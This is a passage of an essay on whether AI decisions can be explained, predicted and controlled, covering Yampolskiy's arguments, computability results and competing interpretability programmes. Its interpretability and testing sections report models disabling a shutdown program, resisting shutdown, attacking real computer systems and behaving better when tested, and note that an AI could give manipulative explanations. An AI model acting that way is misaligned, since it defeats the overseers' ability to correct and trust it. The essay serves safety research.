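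Some critics of Vinge have made forecasts about superintelligence. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and its values to largely determine what the world became. The physicist Michael Nielsen proposed ruling out whatever the laws of physics forbid. Both forecasts are compatible with Yampolskiy's definition of unpredictability because they concern results or limits, while his definition concerns specific actions. His better reply is that many paths lead to any goal and most of them have bad side effects. For example, a passenger who is certain of reaching the airport may still care whether the driver hits a cyclist on the way.

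### Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility

Yampolskiy also relies on two ideas from the theory of computation. One is Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which concerns questions about what programs do, such as whether a program ever outputs the word "refuse". According to the theorem, no single method can answer such a question correctly for every possible program, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

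The reason is that such a method would also solve Turing's halting problem. Suppose someone had a checker that could determine whether any given program ever outputs "refuse". They could take any program P and write a new one that runs P with its output hidden and then, if P stops, outputs "refuse". The new program outputs "refuse" if and only if P stops, so the checker would determine whether P stops. Turing proved that no method can do this for every program.

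The bank has only one network, which takes a fixed number of steps to assess an application, so anyone can find out what it does with that application by running it. Whether the network ever refuses an applicant with no debts is also computable, because a computer could try every possible application. But if an application consists of 100 yes-or-no facts, a computer that tried a billion combinations every second would need about 40 trillion years. A cleverer method might be much faster, as it was for the lender with the table of points, but Rice's theorem does not help decide whether such a method exists for a particular network.

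Rice's theorem is more relevant to an AI that writes and runs its own programs, because no checker can always give the right verdict on those programs. Brcic and Yampolskiy list a result of this kind, that nobody can contain a superintelligence by recognising every harmful plan in advance. But the theorem allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". A cautious developer could block every program the checker did not clear, though this would also block many harmless ones.

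The other idea is computational irreducibility, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's term for processes whose outcome nobody can find faster than by going through the steps. His favourite candidate, rule 30, operates on a row of black and white cells. The colour of each cell in the next row depends on the three cells above it. The new cell is black if only the upper-left cell is black, or if the upper-left cell is white and at least one of the other two is black.

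Starting from one black cell, Rule 30 produces a central column that looks like a series of coin tosses. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about the column. One question is whether computing the nth cell always takes at least about n steps. The obvious method takes about n² steps. Nobody has yet proved even that the column never begins to repeat, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a hobby site about the problem. The proportion of black cells is much easier to forecast than the color of an individual cell. Of the first billion cells, 500,025,038 are black.

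The pattern on a ring of n cells must eventually repeat, because only 2ⁿ patterns are possible. But for the sizes that Wolfram plots, the time before it repeats grows roughly as 2^(0.63n). If that trend continued, a ring of 300 cells would take about 10⁵⁷ steps to repeat. A finite system is predictable in principle, but that doesn't help someone who needs the answer soon.

Irreducibility rules out shortcuts for predicting what a process will do, but people can still run the process, or a copy of it, and see what happens. This works well for a single answer from a network, but less well for an AI that acts in the world for months, because its actions depend on what it encounters and no simulation would present the copy with exactly the same events.

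People also seldom need to know every detail. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested whether a blurred description of a complex process could be simpler than the process itself. They took all 256 rules of the same type as rule 30, grouped the cells into blocks, and replaced each block with a single value, which discarded information. They then looked for a new rule that would predict the blurred pattern correctly from any starting row x:

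C(Aᵀᵗ(x)) = Bᵗ(C(x))

Here A is the original rule, B is the new one, C is the blurring, and T is the number of original steps that correspond to one step of B. The equation holds when running A and then blurring the result gives the same pattern as blurring the starting pattern and then running B.

They found such a description for 240 of the 256 rules. One of these is rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. Merging each group of three neighbouring cells into one cell, which is black only if all three were black, gives a blurred pattern that follows rule 128. Under that rule, a cell is black only if all three cells above it were black. Large black areas therefore shrink steadily from both sides, and anyone can predict when they will disappear, even though the small-scale pattern still looks random.

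In their most striking case, Israeli and Goldenfeld found a completely predictable blurred version of rule 110, which is irreducible because it can carry out any computation that a computer can. But the blurred version shows only whether the sequence white, black, white, black, white occurs, and rule 110 never produces that sequence after the start, so the prediction is correct but nearly useless. They found no blurred version at all for 16 other rules, including rule 30, and did not know whether more computing power would have helped.

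The result still matters because it shows that a system's large-scale behaviour can be predictable even when its details are irreducible. *Prediction* (2010), a review of the subject, makes a similar point about the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in the air of an office. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but we can predict that the air will stay in the room without knowing those paths. It is an empirical question whether the features of an AI's behaviour that matter for safety are more like the air in the office or more like rule 30.

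### Cases in which one is possible without the other

People can sometimes explain an event afterward that nobody could have predicted. A double pendulum, in which one rod swings from the end of another, obeys laws that physics students learn in their first year, yet two that start from almost the same position will soon move quite differently. The research group AI Impacts calculated that in pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it bounces off a disk, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. Anyone could explain why the ball ended up on the left by watching a film of the game and seeing which side of the last disk it hit. But AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* stresses that no amount of intelligence would have allowed a prediction, because nobody can measure the starting position precisely enough.

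Rule 30 is a less clear example than it first appears, because unexplainability is a claim about individual decisions. The rule explains the whole pattern in a few lines, but the only known way to explain why the billionth cell of the column has its colour is to give the full calculation. A system can therefore have a short explanation even when some of its individual outputs do not.

Medicine has many examples of prediction without explanation. Doctors began prescribing aspirin around 1899 and could predict that it would bring down a fever. It was not until 1971 that John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that help cause fever and pain. Until then, doctors based their predictions on experience with patients, which was enough to treat people but not to predict what an untested combination of drugs might do.

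Being able to explain and predict a hurricane is not enough to control it. The explanation is that water evaporates from a warm sea, condenses higher up, and releases heat that draws in more moist air. Forecasters can also predict a storm's path a few days ahead. But from 1962 to 1983 the United States government tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into them, and never showed that this worked.

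Businesses often control systems without explaining them. The bank can cap every loan at €10,000 and require an employee to approve each refusal, whatever the network recommends. These measures limit the network's effect on customers without anyone having to know why it gives an applicant a particular score.

### Whether an explanation is a prediction made afterwards

The philosopher Carl Hempel would have disputed the distinction between being unexplainable and being unpredictable. In his 1965 essay *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, he held that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and the particular conditions that preceded it. For example, a radiator's cracking follows from the fact that water expands when it freezes, the strength of the metal, and last night's temperature. Anyone who had known all this in advance could have predicted the crack. Chart's *Covering Law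 Explanation* summarises the view as "an explanation is a prediction made after the fact". For events governed by chance, Hempel required the laws and conditions to make the event extremely likely.

If Hempel was right, unpredictability and unexplainability are much more closely related than Yampolskiy suggests. On Hempel's view, anyone who had an adequate explanation of a decision in advance could have predicted the decision. So if nobody could have predicted a decision, even with all the information that people can understand, it would have no adequate explanation that people can understand.

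Michael Scriven's best-known counterexample is paresis, a form of brain damage caused by syphilis. Only people with untreated syphilis develop it, but most of them never do. A doctor can tell a patient that he has paresis because his syphilis went untreated, though she could not have predicted that he would get it. Hempel answered that her explanation is incomplete, just as buying a ticket does not explain why someone won the lottery, even though nobody can win without one. Both are partly right because they are answering different questions. Untreated syphilis explains why this patient has paresis and his healthy brother does not, but not why he has it when most other people with untreated syphilis do not. A refused applicant who asks "Why me?" may likewise need a different answer depending on whom she is comparing herself with.

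The flagpole example, usually credited to Sylvain Bromberger, is a case of prediction without explanation. When the sun is 45° above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. You can calculate the pole's height from the shadow and the laws of optics, and the calculation has the form that Hempel required, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* points out, Hempel's account concerns only logical form and does not mention any physical connection between the event and what explains it. Hempel firmly defended only the claim that every explanation could serve as a prediction, and was less sure that every prediction could serve as an explanation.

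The flagpole example has a close parallel in AI. Suppose an analyst can predict every refusal from the applicant's postcode, but the network uses applicants' debts, which happen to be high in the same postcodes. If she concludes that the network refuses people because of their postcode, she is wrong, even though all her predictions were correct. Her predictions would also fail if a debtor moved to a richer area. Predicting a system's outputs accurately is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is faithful.

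A restricted version of Hempel's claim holds for AI systems. Suppose someone has a complete explanation of how a network turns any application into a decision, and the explanation is simple enough for her to work through by hand in the time available. She can then predict the network's decision on any application she sees before the network processes it. So if people cannot predict a system's decisions, nobody has an explanation of this kind.

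People may be able to explain a decision they could not have predicted, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 may mean trying a couple of dozen candidates, but someone who is told "89 and 97" can confirm the answer with one multiplication. Similarly, a club chess player might never find the queen sacrifice that a chess program uses to force checkmate in 12 moves, yet follow every step when someone shows it to her. She would then understand why the move is good, though not necessarily why the program chose it.

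An explanation given after a decision can still help predict similar cases. The applicant whose income and repayment record earned her 70 points knows that the same model would approve anyone else with those two scores, but she cannot predict from this what it would do with an applicant who had 55.

A system can be predictable without being explainable. A person with a copy of the network can predict all its answers by running it, without understanding any of them. The treasurer could still forecast next month's approvals even if some of the network's decisions were unexplainable.

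### What control requires

Under Brcic and Yampolskiy's broad definition, one system controls another if it can influence the other to bring about the states it wants. In his 2020 paper on control, Yampolskiy sets a higher standard for controlling superintelligence, asking how humanity can "remain safely in control" while still benefiting from it. Keeping the system switched off would not meet this standard, because nobody would benefit.

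Yampolskiy describes four kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under *explicit* control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. The passenger needs no explanation, because the car stopped on her order. But she needs to predict the consequences of the car obeying her literally, because the car won't consider them. Under *implicit* control, the car pulls over at the first safe place. She doesn't have to predict where that will be, only that the car will stop soon and safely, which she can do from experience with similar cars.

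Explanation matters most under *aligned* control. The car's software infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. If it guessed wrong, she has to find out what it assumed before she can correct it. Even a correct guess may need checking, because the journey would look the same if the owner of the rest stop had paid the manufacturer to send passengers there. Under *delegated* control, the car takes her to the gym without being told to, because its software has concluded that she would benefit from a workout. She needs neither explanation nor prediction for this because, as Yampolskiy says, the AI is in control. But she would want an explanation or a prediction before deciding to hand over control.

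Yampolskiy also mentions a hybrid, in which a person and an AI merge. He expects the human part to become a bottleneck and eventually drop out. He calls another category capability control, which includes off switches and restricted environments. A guard can cut the power without explaining or predicting anything, if the switch works and the system cannot stop her from using it. Yampolskiy considers such measures temporary at best.

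Yampolskiy's formal proof that control is impossible covers only explicit control. It relies on the order "Disobey!", which an AI disobeys whether or not it does what the order says. Brcic and Yampolskiy observe that the same proof would apply to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human being, and even to people's control over themselves. Since nothing could carry out this order, we can infer little from it about orders such as "stay below the speed limit". For the other kinds of control, Yampolskiy argues less formally that people can gain safety only by giving up control, and vice versa.

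A theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby seems to link control more closely to understanding. It states that the simplest optimal regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But as Brcic and Yampolskiy note, the theorem covers only optimal regulators, not those that are merely good enough. A simple thermostat, for example, measures the temperature and switches on the heating when the room gets too cold, without a model of the weather or of the guests in the room.

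Control of this kind acts only after something has gone wrong. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Ashby observes that a regulator which responds only to errors can never be perfect, because if it kept the error at zero it would have no information to act on. This is acceptable for a thermostat, since a room that is briefly a degree too cold can be warmed again. But the method cannot correct what Brcic and Yampolskiy call a catastrophic outcome, a state from which there is no way back to the states people want. To prevent one, people need good grounds to believe beforehand that the system will stay within safe limits. An explanation of how the system works could provide those grounds, and so might extensive testing or a physical barrier. If some decisions are unexplainable, people have to depend more on testing and barriers for those decisions.

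Anyone who can reliably keep a system within certain limits can also predict that it will stay within them, so if nobody can predict that, nobody has reliable control. Yampolskiy's proof does not rule out this kind of prediction, because it concerns exact actions. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a novice playing against a powerful chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over.

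## Four opposing views on whether explanation is possible or needed

A bank that cannot explain its loan network can pay researchers to study the network's internal workings, settle for understanding the parts that matter most, replace it with a simpler model, or test it thoroughly without trying to explain how it works. Each option has defenders who think it is the right approach to AI much more broadly. None of them sees unexplainable decisions as the obstacle Yampolskiy does, but they disagree about why, and some of their arguments conflict.

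### Taking trained networks apart

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, started one of the first systematic attempts to reverse-engineer trained networks. In their 2020 essay *Zoom In*, he and his colleagues at OpenAI made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that a network's basic units are features, the properties it represents internally. The second is that its weights connect these features into circuits, small parts of the network that compute one feature from others. The third is that different networks develop similar features and circuits. Olah and his colleagues hoped that features might do for the study of networks what cells did for biology.

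In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an image network that detects cars partly by checking whether it has detected wheels underneath. A loan network might similarly compute financial strain from income and debts, then combine it with the applicant's repayment record. An engineer who had traced these steps could explain a refusal without listing any weights. She could also check each step by changing one feature and seeing whether the next one changed. If networks have this structure, the limits of human memory that Yampolskiy stresses matter less, because nobody has to consider every variable at once.

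Eric Ho, of the interpretability company Goodfire, gives another reason for optimism. Biologists have learned a great deal from imperfect measurements, whereas AI researchers can read every number in a network and repeat any experiment as often as their resources allow. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, he guesses that fewer than 150 people work on interpretability full time, and he expects AI systems to take over much of the tedious work. He grants that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers will eventually be able to explain. Full access lets researchers test an explanation once they have one, but it does not produce understanding by itself, as Weinberg's mountain of computer tape illustrates.

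In his April 2025 essay, Amodei mainly argues that interpretability research is urgent. He compares judging a model by questioning it and watching how it behaves to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it. Amodei wants an "MRI for AI", a scan of a model's internals that would find tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses that let users trick the model into helping with something dangerous. He would "bet strongly" on having such a scan within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

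He worried that even this might be too slow, because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. This is one reason he supported limits on chip exports to China. The limits might give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, part of which could be spent on interpretability.

A doctor can find a tumour on an MRI scan without understanding every cell, and Amodei wants a similar scan for AI that would detect dangerous tendencies without explaining every decision. Such a scan might find most of these tendencies even if Yampolskiy is right that some decisions have no explanation that is both accurate and comprehensible. But people would also want to rely on a clean result, and they could do so only if the scan rarely missed a problem.

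Anthropic now uses interpretability more widely. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, it reported that interpretability had become an important part of how it assesses whether its models behave as intended. All its recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, include interpretability evidence. But Anthropic is still some way from using interpretability to reliably detect most problems.

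On 3 December, Jack Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, but over the past year had turned to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of his reasons is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers may catch fewer problems by reading what the models write. Another is that Anthropic's Claude and other systems have misbehaved in serious ways, including by attacking real computer systems, and investigators need to find out why. These reasons explain the team's urgency, but they don't show that full understanding is impossible. Some researchers have become more hopeful about achieving it. One of them, Nick Cammarata, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most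 neurons even in very large models.

### Understanding enough to be useful

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had changed course a year earlier. Its leader, Neel Nanda, and his colleagues announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, posted in December 2025. They admit that, in a strict sense, they have given up on complete reverse-engineering. They think partial understanding will contribute more to their ultimate goal, which is for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) to turn out well.

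They made this decision partly because they believe that a network has some legible structure, which contains the main factors behind its behaviour, and a "long tail" of messy rules of thumb that also improve its performance. Researchers have had success studying the legible structure but have made little progress on the rest. Experiments can also mislead them, because a network often compensates when they switch off one of its parts. The team does not rule out that a more ambitious approach could work with enough time, but wants researchers to judge every approach by what it enables them to do.

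In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) adds a reason from his own experience. His team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, additional networks that split a model's activations into separate features. At first they measured progress by how accurately the features could reconstruct the original activations. The accuracy improved, but nobody knew how good it had to be, and Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024. He learned more once the team began trying to use the technique for specific tasks. It was good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

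The team now tests its ideas on proxy tasks, which have a clear result on current models and resemble a problem that is expected to matter later. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an investigation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the model learned, while solving maths problems, that it would be shut down before it could finish, it sometimes disabled the shutdown program. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it seemed confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, although its behaviour had looked like a drive for self-preservation. When they told it clearly that the shutdown took priority, it complied every time.

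This explanation leaves out every weight in the network, but it led to a prediction that could have failed. Its scope is narrow. It identifies the conflict but not how the network resolved it, and other researchers found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even after the same clarification.

In July 2025, Nanda told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be a real help if developers combined it with other methods. How much it helps depends on the purpose. Suppose a tool detects each concept a model uses with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. If a decision depends on ten concepts, the tool will find all of them only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so it will usually fail to explain the decision completely. But if a plan to deceive people involves three suspicious concepts, the tool will miss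 all three only once in a thousand times (0.1³ = 0.001), so it can still be a good alarm. These figures assume independence, though, and a tool that misses one suspicious concept may miss the other two for the same reason.

One reader objected that researchers who choose projects by their expected usefulness will miss the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for. Nanda and his colleagues concede this might be true, and they disagree among themselves about how much undirected research the field needs. They want some researchers to continue it but think too many already prefer it.

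Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more sceptical. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that large AI models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, with a huge number of parts that affect one another weakly and nonlinearly. Few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the contributions of neurons, and people often cannot explain their own choices. A driver may take one parking space rather than the next because of many small things she could not name. In their view, it is only an assumption that AI models reason in steps humans could grasp.

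They also argue that any explanation short enough for people to keep in mind will omit the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, and these are often the dangerous ones. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If so short a text captured how the model behaves, they suggest, developers could probably have built a much smaller model.

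Like Yampolskiy's compression argument, the argument from size is about the whole model, but a single decision may use only a little of it. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, and it also applies to representation engineering, the approach Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. Researchers who use it look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a property such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. A pattern that corresponds to honesty in ordinary conversations may not do so in a very unusual one.

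Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that safety does not require a full account of the mechanism, because developers can measure and adjust these patterns directly. They suggest that Amodei's own comparison to an MRI supports them, since a scan shows which areas of the brain are active but does not trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

### Choosing a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks banks should not use black boxes for loans at all. In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she described a dilemma for a bank that explains its network with a simpler model that imitates it. If the simpler model agrees with the network about every applicant, the bank can use it instead of the network. If it disagrees about some applicants, it is wrong about how the network treats them, and people have reason to doubt it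 in other cases too.

Her dilemma works well against simple models meant to explain a whole network, but less well against explanations of single decisions. The lender could not have replaced its model with the explanation it gave the applicant with 70 points, because that explanation does not determine the decision for anyone with a lower score for the same two features.

Yampolskiy thinks that a system would make worse decisions if it were restricted to explainable ones. Rudin denies this for many of the decisions that matter most. She explained why in an August 2026 interview with Ella Scallan, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*.

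Her doubts began when she was helping the company Con Edison maintain New York's power grid. The data included barely intelligible repair tickets and records of cables from as far back as the 1880s. A black-box model recommended repairs that made no sense. She then switched to very simple models. Because the company's engineers could understand these, they could point out mistakes in both the models and the data, which led to better decisions and more accurate predictions than the black box's.

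Rudin and her collaborators have also proved that, under quite general conditions, simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy. Loan data are noisy in this sense because whether a borrower repays depends partly on events that aren't on the loan application, such as a later illness. The noise makes it hard to tell good models apart, so many different models fit the data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The more good models there are, the more likely it is that some are simple.

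Suppose a bank tests a network and a short scorecard on 10,000 past customers. The network predicts 8,000 cases correctly and the scorecard 7,980. They disagree on 600 customers, and the network is right on 310 of these and the scorecard on 290. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 44% of the time. The bank therefore has no good evidence that the network is better, and the scorecard is much easier to explain.

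The example also has a problem that explaining the model would not solve. Some of those 600 customers would get a loan under one model but not the other, so if they are refused, it is partly because the bank happened to choose that model. Rudin recommends studying all the good models together. Some facts about applicants may matter in every model, and others only in some.

It is less clear whether her case extends to language models. She makes it for loans, criminal risk and many problems in healthcare, where the data are too noisy to support a complicated model. Text is also unpredictable, since many different words can follow any sentence. But developers train language models on trillions of words, which is enough data to distinguish even subtle patterns from noise. A model that can answer questions about chemistry and medieval history also needs to contain far more information than any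 scorecard could.

Developers could in principle make a large model readable by keeping its facts in a database that anyone can consult and making the rest of the system small and simple. The Rashomon effect gives some reason to look for such designs but does not guarantee that a good one exists. Rudin's own work extends beyond tables of data. Her group has built networks that classify a photograph of a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of earlier photographs, and she is now working on interpretable AI-generated music. But Google DeepMind's team saw no sign in 2025 that inherently interpretable models would become cheap enough to compete with the most advanced ones. A bank could adopt Rudin's approach now, but for language models it is so far a research project.

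### Testing instead of explaining

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London argues that medicine has long managed without the explanations people demand of AI. He cites aspirin, and also lithium, which doctors have used for decades to stabilise mood in bipolar disorder although researchers are still unsure how it works. London argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, getting good results and verifying them can matter more than explaining them.

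A good explanation can also mislead people. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The reasoning was sensible, and the drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but a trial reported in 1991 revealed that the treatment was killing people. Of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

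London's comparison with drugs supports using an unexplained system for tasks on which people have tested it, and he would restrict its use to those tasks. The comparison is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI, which people use for things nobody has tried before. Unlike a drug, an AI system may also work differently when it is being tested. Nanda and his colleagues describe how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised that it was being tested.

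Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a system passes n independent tests in a row, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show this way that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure, all representative of how people will use it. This is feasible for a loan network, but not for decisions that come up only once, such as how to respond to an unprecedented crisis.

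Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and their colleagues propose a different way to do without explanations. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, first released in 2023, they call for a field of research on predicting whether an AI system's results will be valid, which can mean correct, safe or fair. They think developers should prioritize this predictability over performance.

For example, suppose a bank has 1,000 applications to decide. One network gets 900 of them right, and its 100 mistakes are scattered unpredictably. Another gets only 850 right, but 140 of its 150 mistakes involve the 200 self-employed applicants. If an employee decides those 200 cases, the second network will make 10 mistakes in the remaining 800. The bank might well prefer it, even if nobody knows why it misjudges the self-employed.

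Yampolskiy's argument about unpredictability does not rule this out, because it concerns which action a system will take, and the bank only needs to know when the network is likely to be wrong. It can learn that only if someone has checked enough of the network's earlier decisions, which the bank can do by waiting to see who repays. But if nobody can evaluate a superintelligence's decisions even afterwards, there will be no record of successes and failures from which to predict whether its next decision will be right.

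In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022), Advait Sarkar accepts much of Yampolskiy's reasoning but is not very worried. He agrees that explanations have to leave out more as models grow, and concludes that explainability may never win its race against complexity. But he argues that people cannot fully explain themselves either, and they get along well enough. An employee who arrives late and says that her bus was cancelled has given a good explanation without describing what went on in her brain, because she and her boss both understand that the question is why she was late rather than on time.

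Sarkar adds that people can benefit from a model before anyone can explain it, and even if the model is wrong. For centuries astronomers accurately predicted the movements of the planets using a theory that put the Earth at the centre. Explanations also take labour and computing power, which may not be justified for something like a spelling checker, whose user can correct the mistakes herself. Sarkar accepts that explanations are essential where errors have very serious consequences, as in diagnosing disease.

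The comparison with people has a limit. The employee's boss knows about buses and can find out whether the employee's bus was cancelled, but someone given an equally short explanation by a highly advanced AI may be unable to check it and may not share the concepts behind it. Sarkar himself warns that such a system could learn to give explanations that manipulate people. His argument is therefore most convincing for everyday uses of AI, whereas Yampolskiy is mainly concerned with superintelligence.

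### Five points of disagreement

Some of this dispute is about how complete an explanation must be. Yampolskiy requires complete accuracy, and Rudin's dilemma applies the same standard to a simple imitation of a model. Nanda accepts an explanation that identifies the main factors and predicts what happens when someone changes them. Sarkar's standard depends on what the person asking wants to know. Until they agree on a standard, one person can call a decision explained and another can call it unexplainable without either being wrong about how the system works.

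Whether trained networks have readable parts is an empirical question. Olah's programme depends on such parts existing, while Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that they are the right place to look for explanations. Even if researchers can read many of the parts, the messy rules that remain may still decide some cases.

An AI system might also explain itself. Nanda's team relied on Gemini's written reasoning and then tested what it suggested, while Amodei thinks a model's answers are poor evidence if the model may be deceptive. The issue is whether such reports describe the process that produced the decision.

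Accurate reports would still be of little use to people who could not understand them. Yampolskiy thinks a sufficiently intelligent system would use concepts beyond human understanding. Ho, by contrast, hopes researchers will extract new scientific ideas from AI models and learn from them.

Finally, the views differ on what people gain from an explanation. Amodei expects it to reveal dangers that tests would miss, and Rudin found that it helped engineers correct their data. London would trust a well-tested system without one. If he is right about advanced AI as well as medicine, a decision could be unexplainable without being especially dangerous.

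## How much an explanation may leave out

Yampolskiy's argument concerns explanations that are completely accurate. Most people would accept one that is right in 99 cases out of 100, and mathematicians can study how long such an explanation has to be and how much work it takes to find. Some of their theorems are discouraging, but the most discouraging depend on assumptions that trained networks may not meet.

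### Length and error

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Shrisha Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model. He measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes a function. The smallest error that an explanation of at most k bits can have is then

ε(k) = min E(f, g), over all g with K(g) ≤ k

where f is the model, g the explanation, K(g) its Kolmogorov complexity, and E(f, g) the error, either on average or in the worst case. Allowing more bits can only reduce this error, and Rao proves that it reaches zero only when k reaches K(f), the complexity of the model itself.

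This theorem follows almost immediately from the definitions, though it looks like a proof of unexplainability. An explanation that matched the model on every input would compute the same function, so the shortest program for one is also the shortest program for the other. That program may be far shorter than the network's list of weights, as it would be for a network that computes parity. No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so the theorem can't be used to find how short the explanation of a particular network could be.

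Rao also considers rules drawn at random, and claims that any explanation much shorter than the full table of answers is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. His proof works only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. If a random rule uses 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, its table fills 53 pages. The proof then shows that almost certainly no text of nine pages or fewer is right for more than three-quarters of applicants. The claim is false for longer texts. A 40-page text could record the first three-quarters of the table and answer "no" to everything else, and be wrong for only about one applicant in eight.

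Training does not produce random rules, so Rao's results on smooth functions, whose outputs change gradually with their inputs, are more relevant. He explains such a function by dividing the possible inputs into small boxes and giving one value for each box. If each input is split into ten ranges, a function of one input needs ten boxes and a function of ten inputs needs ten billion. Rao offers a proof that no shorter explanation exists, but it cannot hold for every smooth function. A model that gives everybody the same score is smooth, and it can be described with one number. Some smooth functions do need enormous descriptions, but the theorem does not show whether trained networks are among them.

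Rao uses these results to warn regulators that they cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret, and negligible error all at once. The warning applies to explanations of a whole model. The European judges in the Dun & Bradstreet case asked only for an intelligible account of how one customer's data led to one rating.

### The cost of finding a reason

A short explanation may exist and still be very hard to find. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied this difficulty for three kinds of model whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. These were linear models, which add up points as the lender's table does, neural networks, and decision diagrams, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions that never repeat a question along any route. For each kind, they worked out how the worst-case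 computing time for answering a question about one decision grows with the size of the model.

| Question about one decision | Linear model | Decision diagram | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k facts alter the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these facts guarantee the decision? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Do any k facts guarantee the decision? | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
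| If only these facts are fixed, how many combinations of the others give a yes? | #P-complete | fast | #P-complete |

A method is "fast" here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a fast way to find one, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Nobody expects a fast method for coNP-complete or #P-complete problems either.

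Answering the third question means finding a small sufficient reason. In a linear model, one can rank the facts by how strongly each pushed towards the decision, keep the top k, and check whether all the others together could reverse the decision. This works because the facts' effects add up. In a neural network the effects interact, so even checking a proposed reason is hard. Finding a small one is harder still, and would probably remain hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem in one step.

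These results fit the common belief that networks are harder to interpret than simpler models. Under a further assumption, Barceló and colleagues also show that questions about networks with 36 layers are harder to answer than questions about networks with 6. But the results concern the worst case, which the paper lists as a limitation. The proofs rely on a network's ability to imitate any logical circuit, which means some networks encode logical puzzles that nobody can solve quickly, but a network trained on loan repayments has no obvious reason to contain such a puzzle.

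The third question is about the *smallest* reason, which Barceló and colleagues prove is hard to find even for a decision tree, a kind of model people usually consider readable. Anyone can find a good reason in a tree by following the applicant's route through it, since the answers along that route guarantee the decision. Few applicants would mind if the route contained eight conditions when six would have been enough.

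Allowing a little error makes the task much easier. Suppose a bank suspects that high debts and two missed payments are enough for its network to refuse any applicant. A computer can fix those facts, fill in the rest of the application at random, and repeat this 10,000 times. If the network refuses every time, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of such applications are exceptions. The test takes no longer for a worst-case network. But the bank doesn't learn what the exceptions are, and real applicants may differ from random ones.

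Very rare exceptions can be harder to count in neural networks than in linear models. For linear models, Barceló and colleagues describe an efficient way to estimate, to within a small percentage, how many combinations give a particular answer, even when very few do. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can do this for every neural network. An applicant can accept this limitation, but a safety researcher may care most about the rare exceptions.

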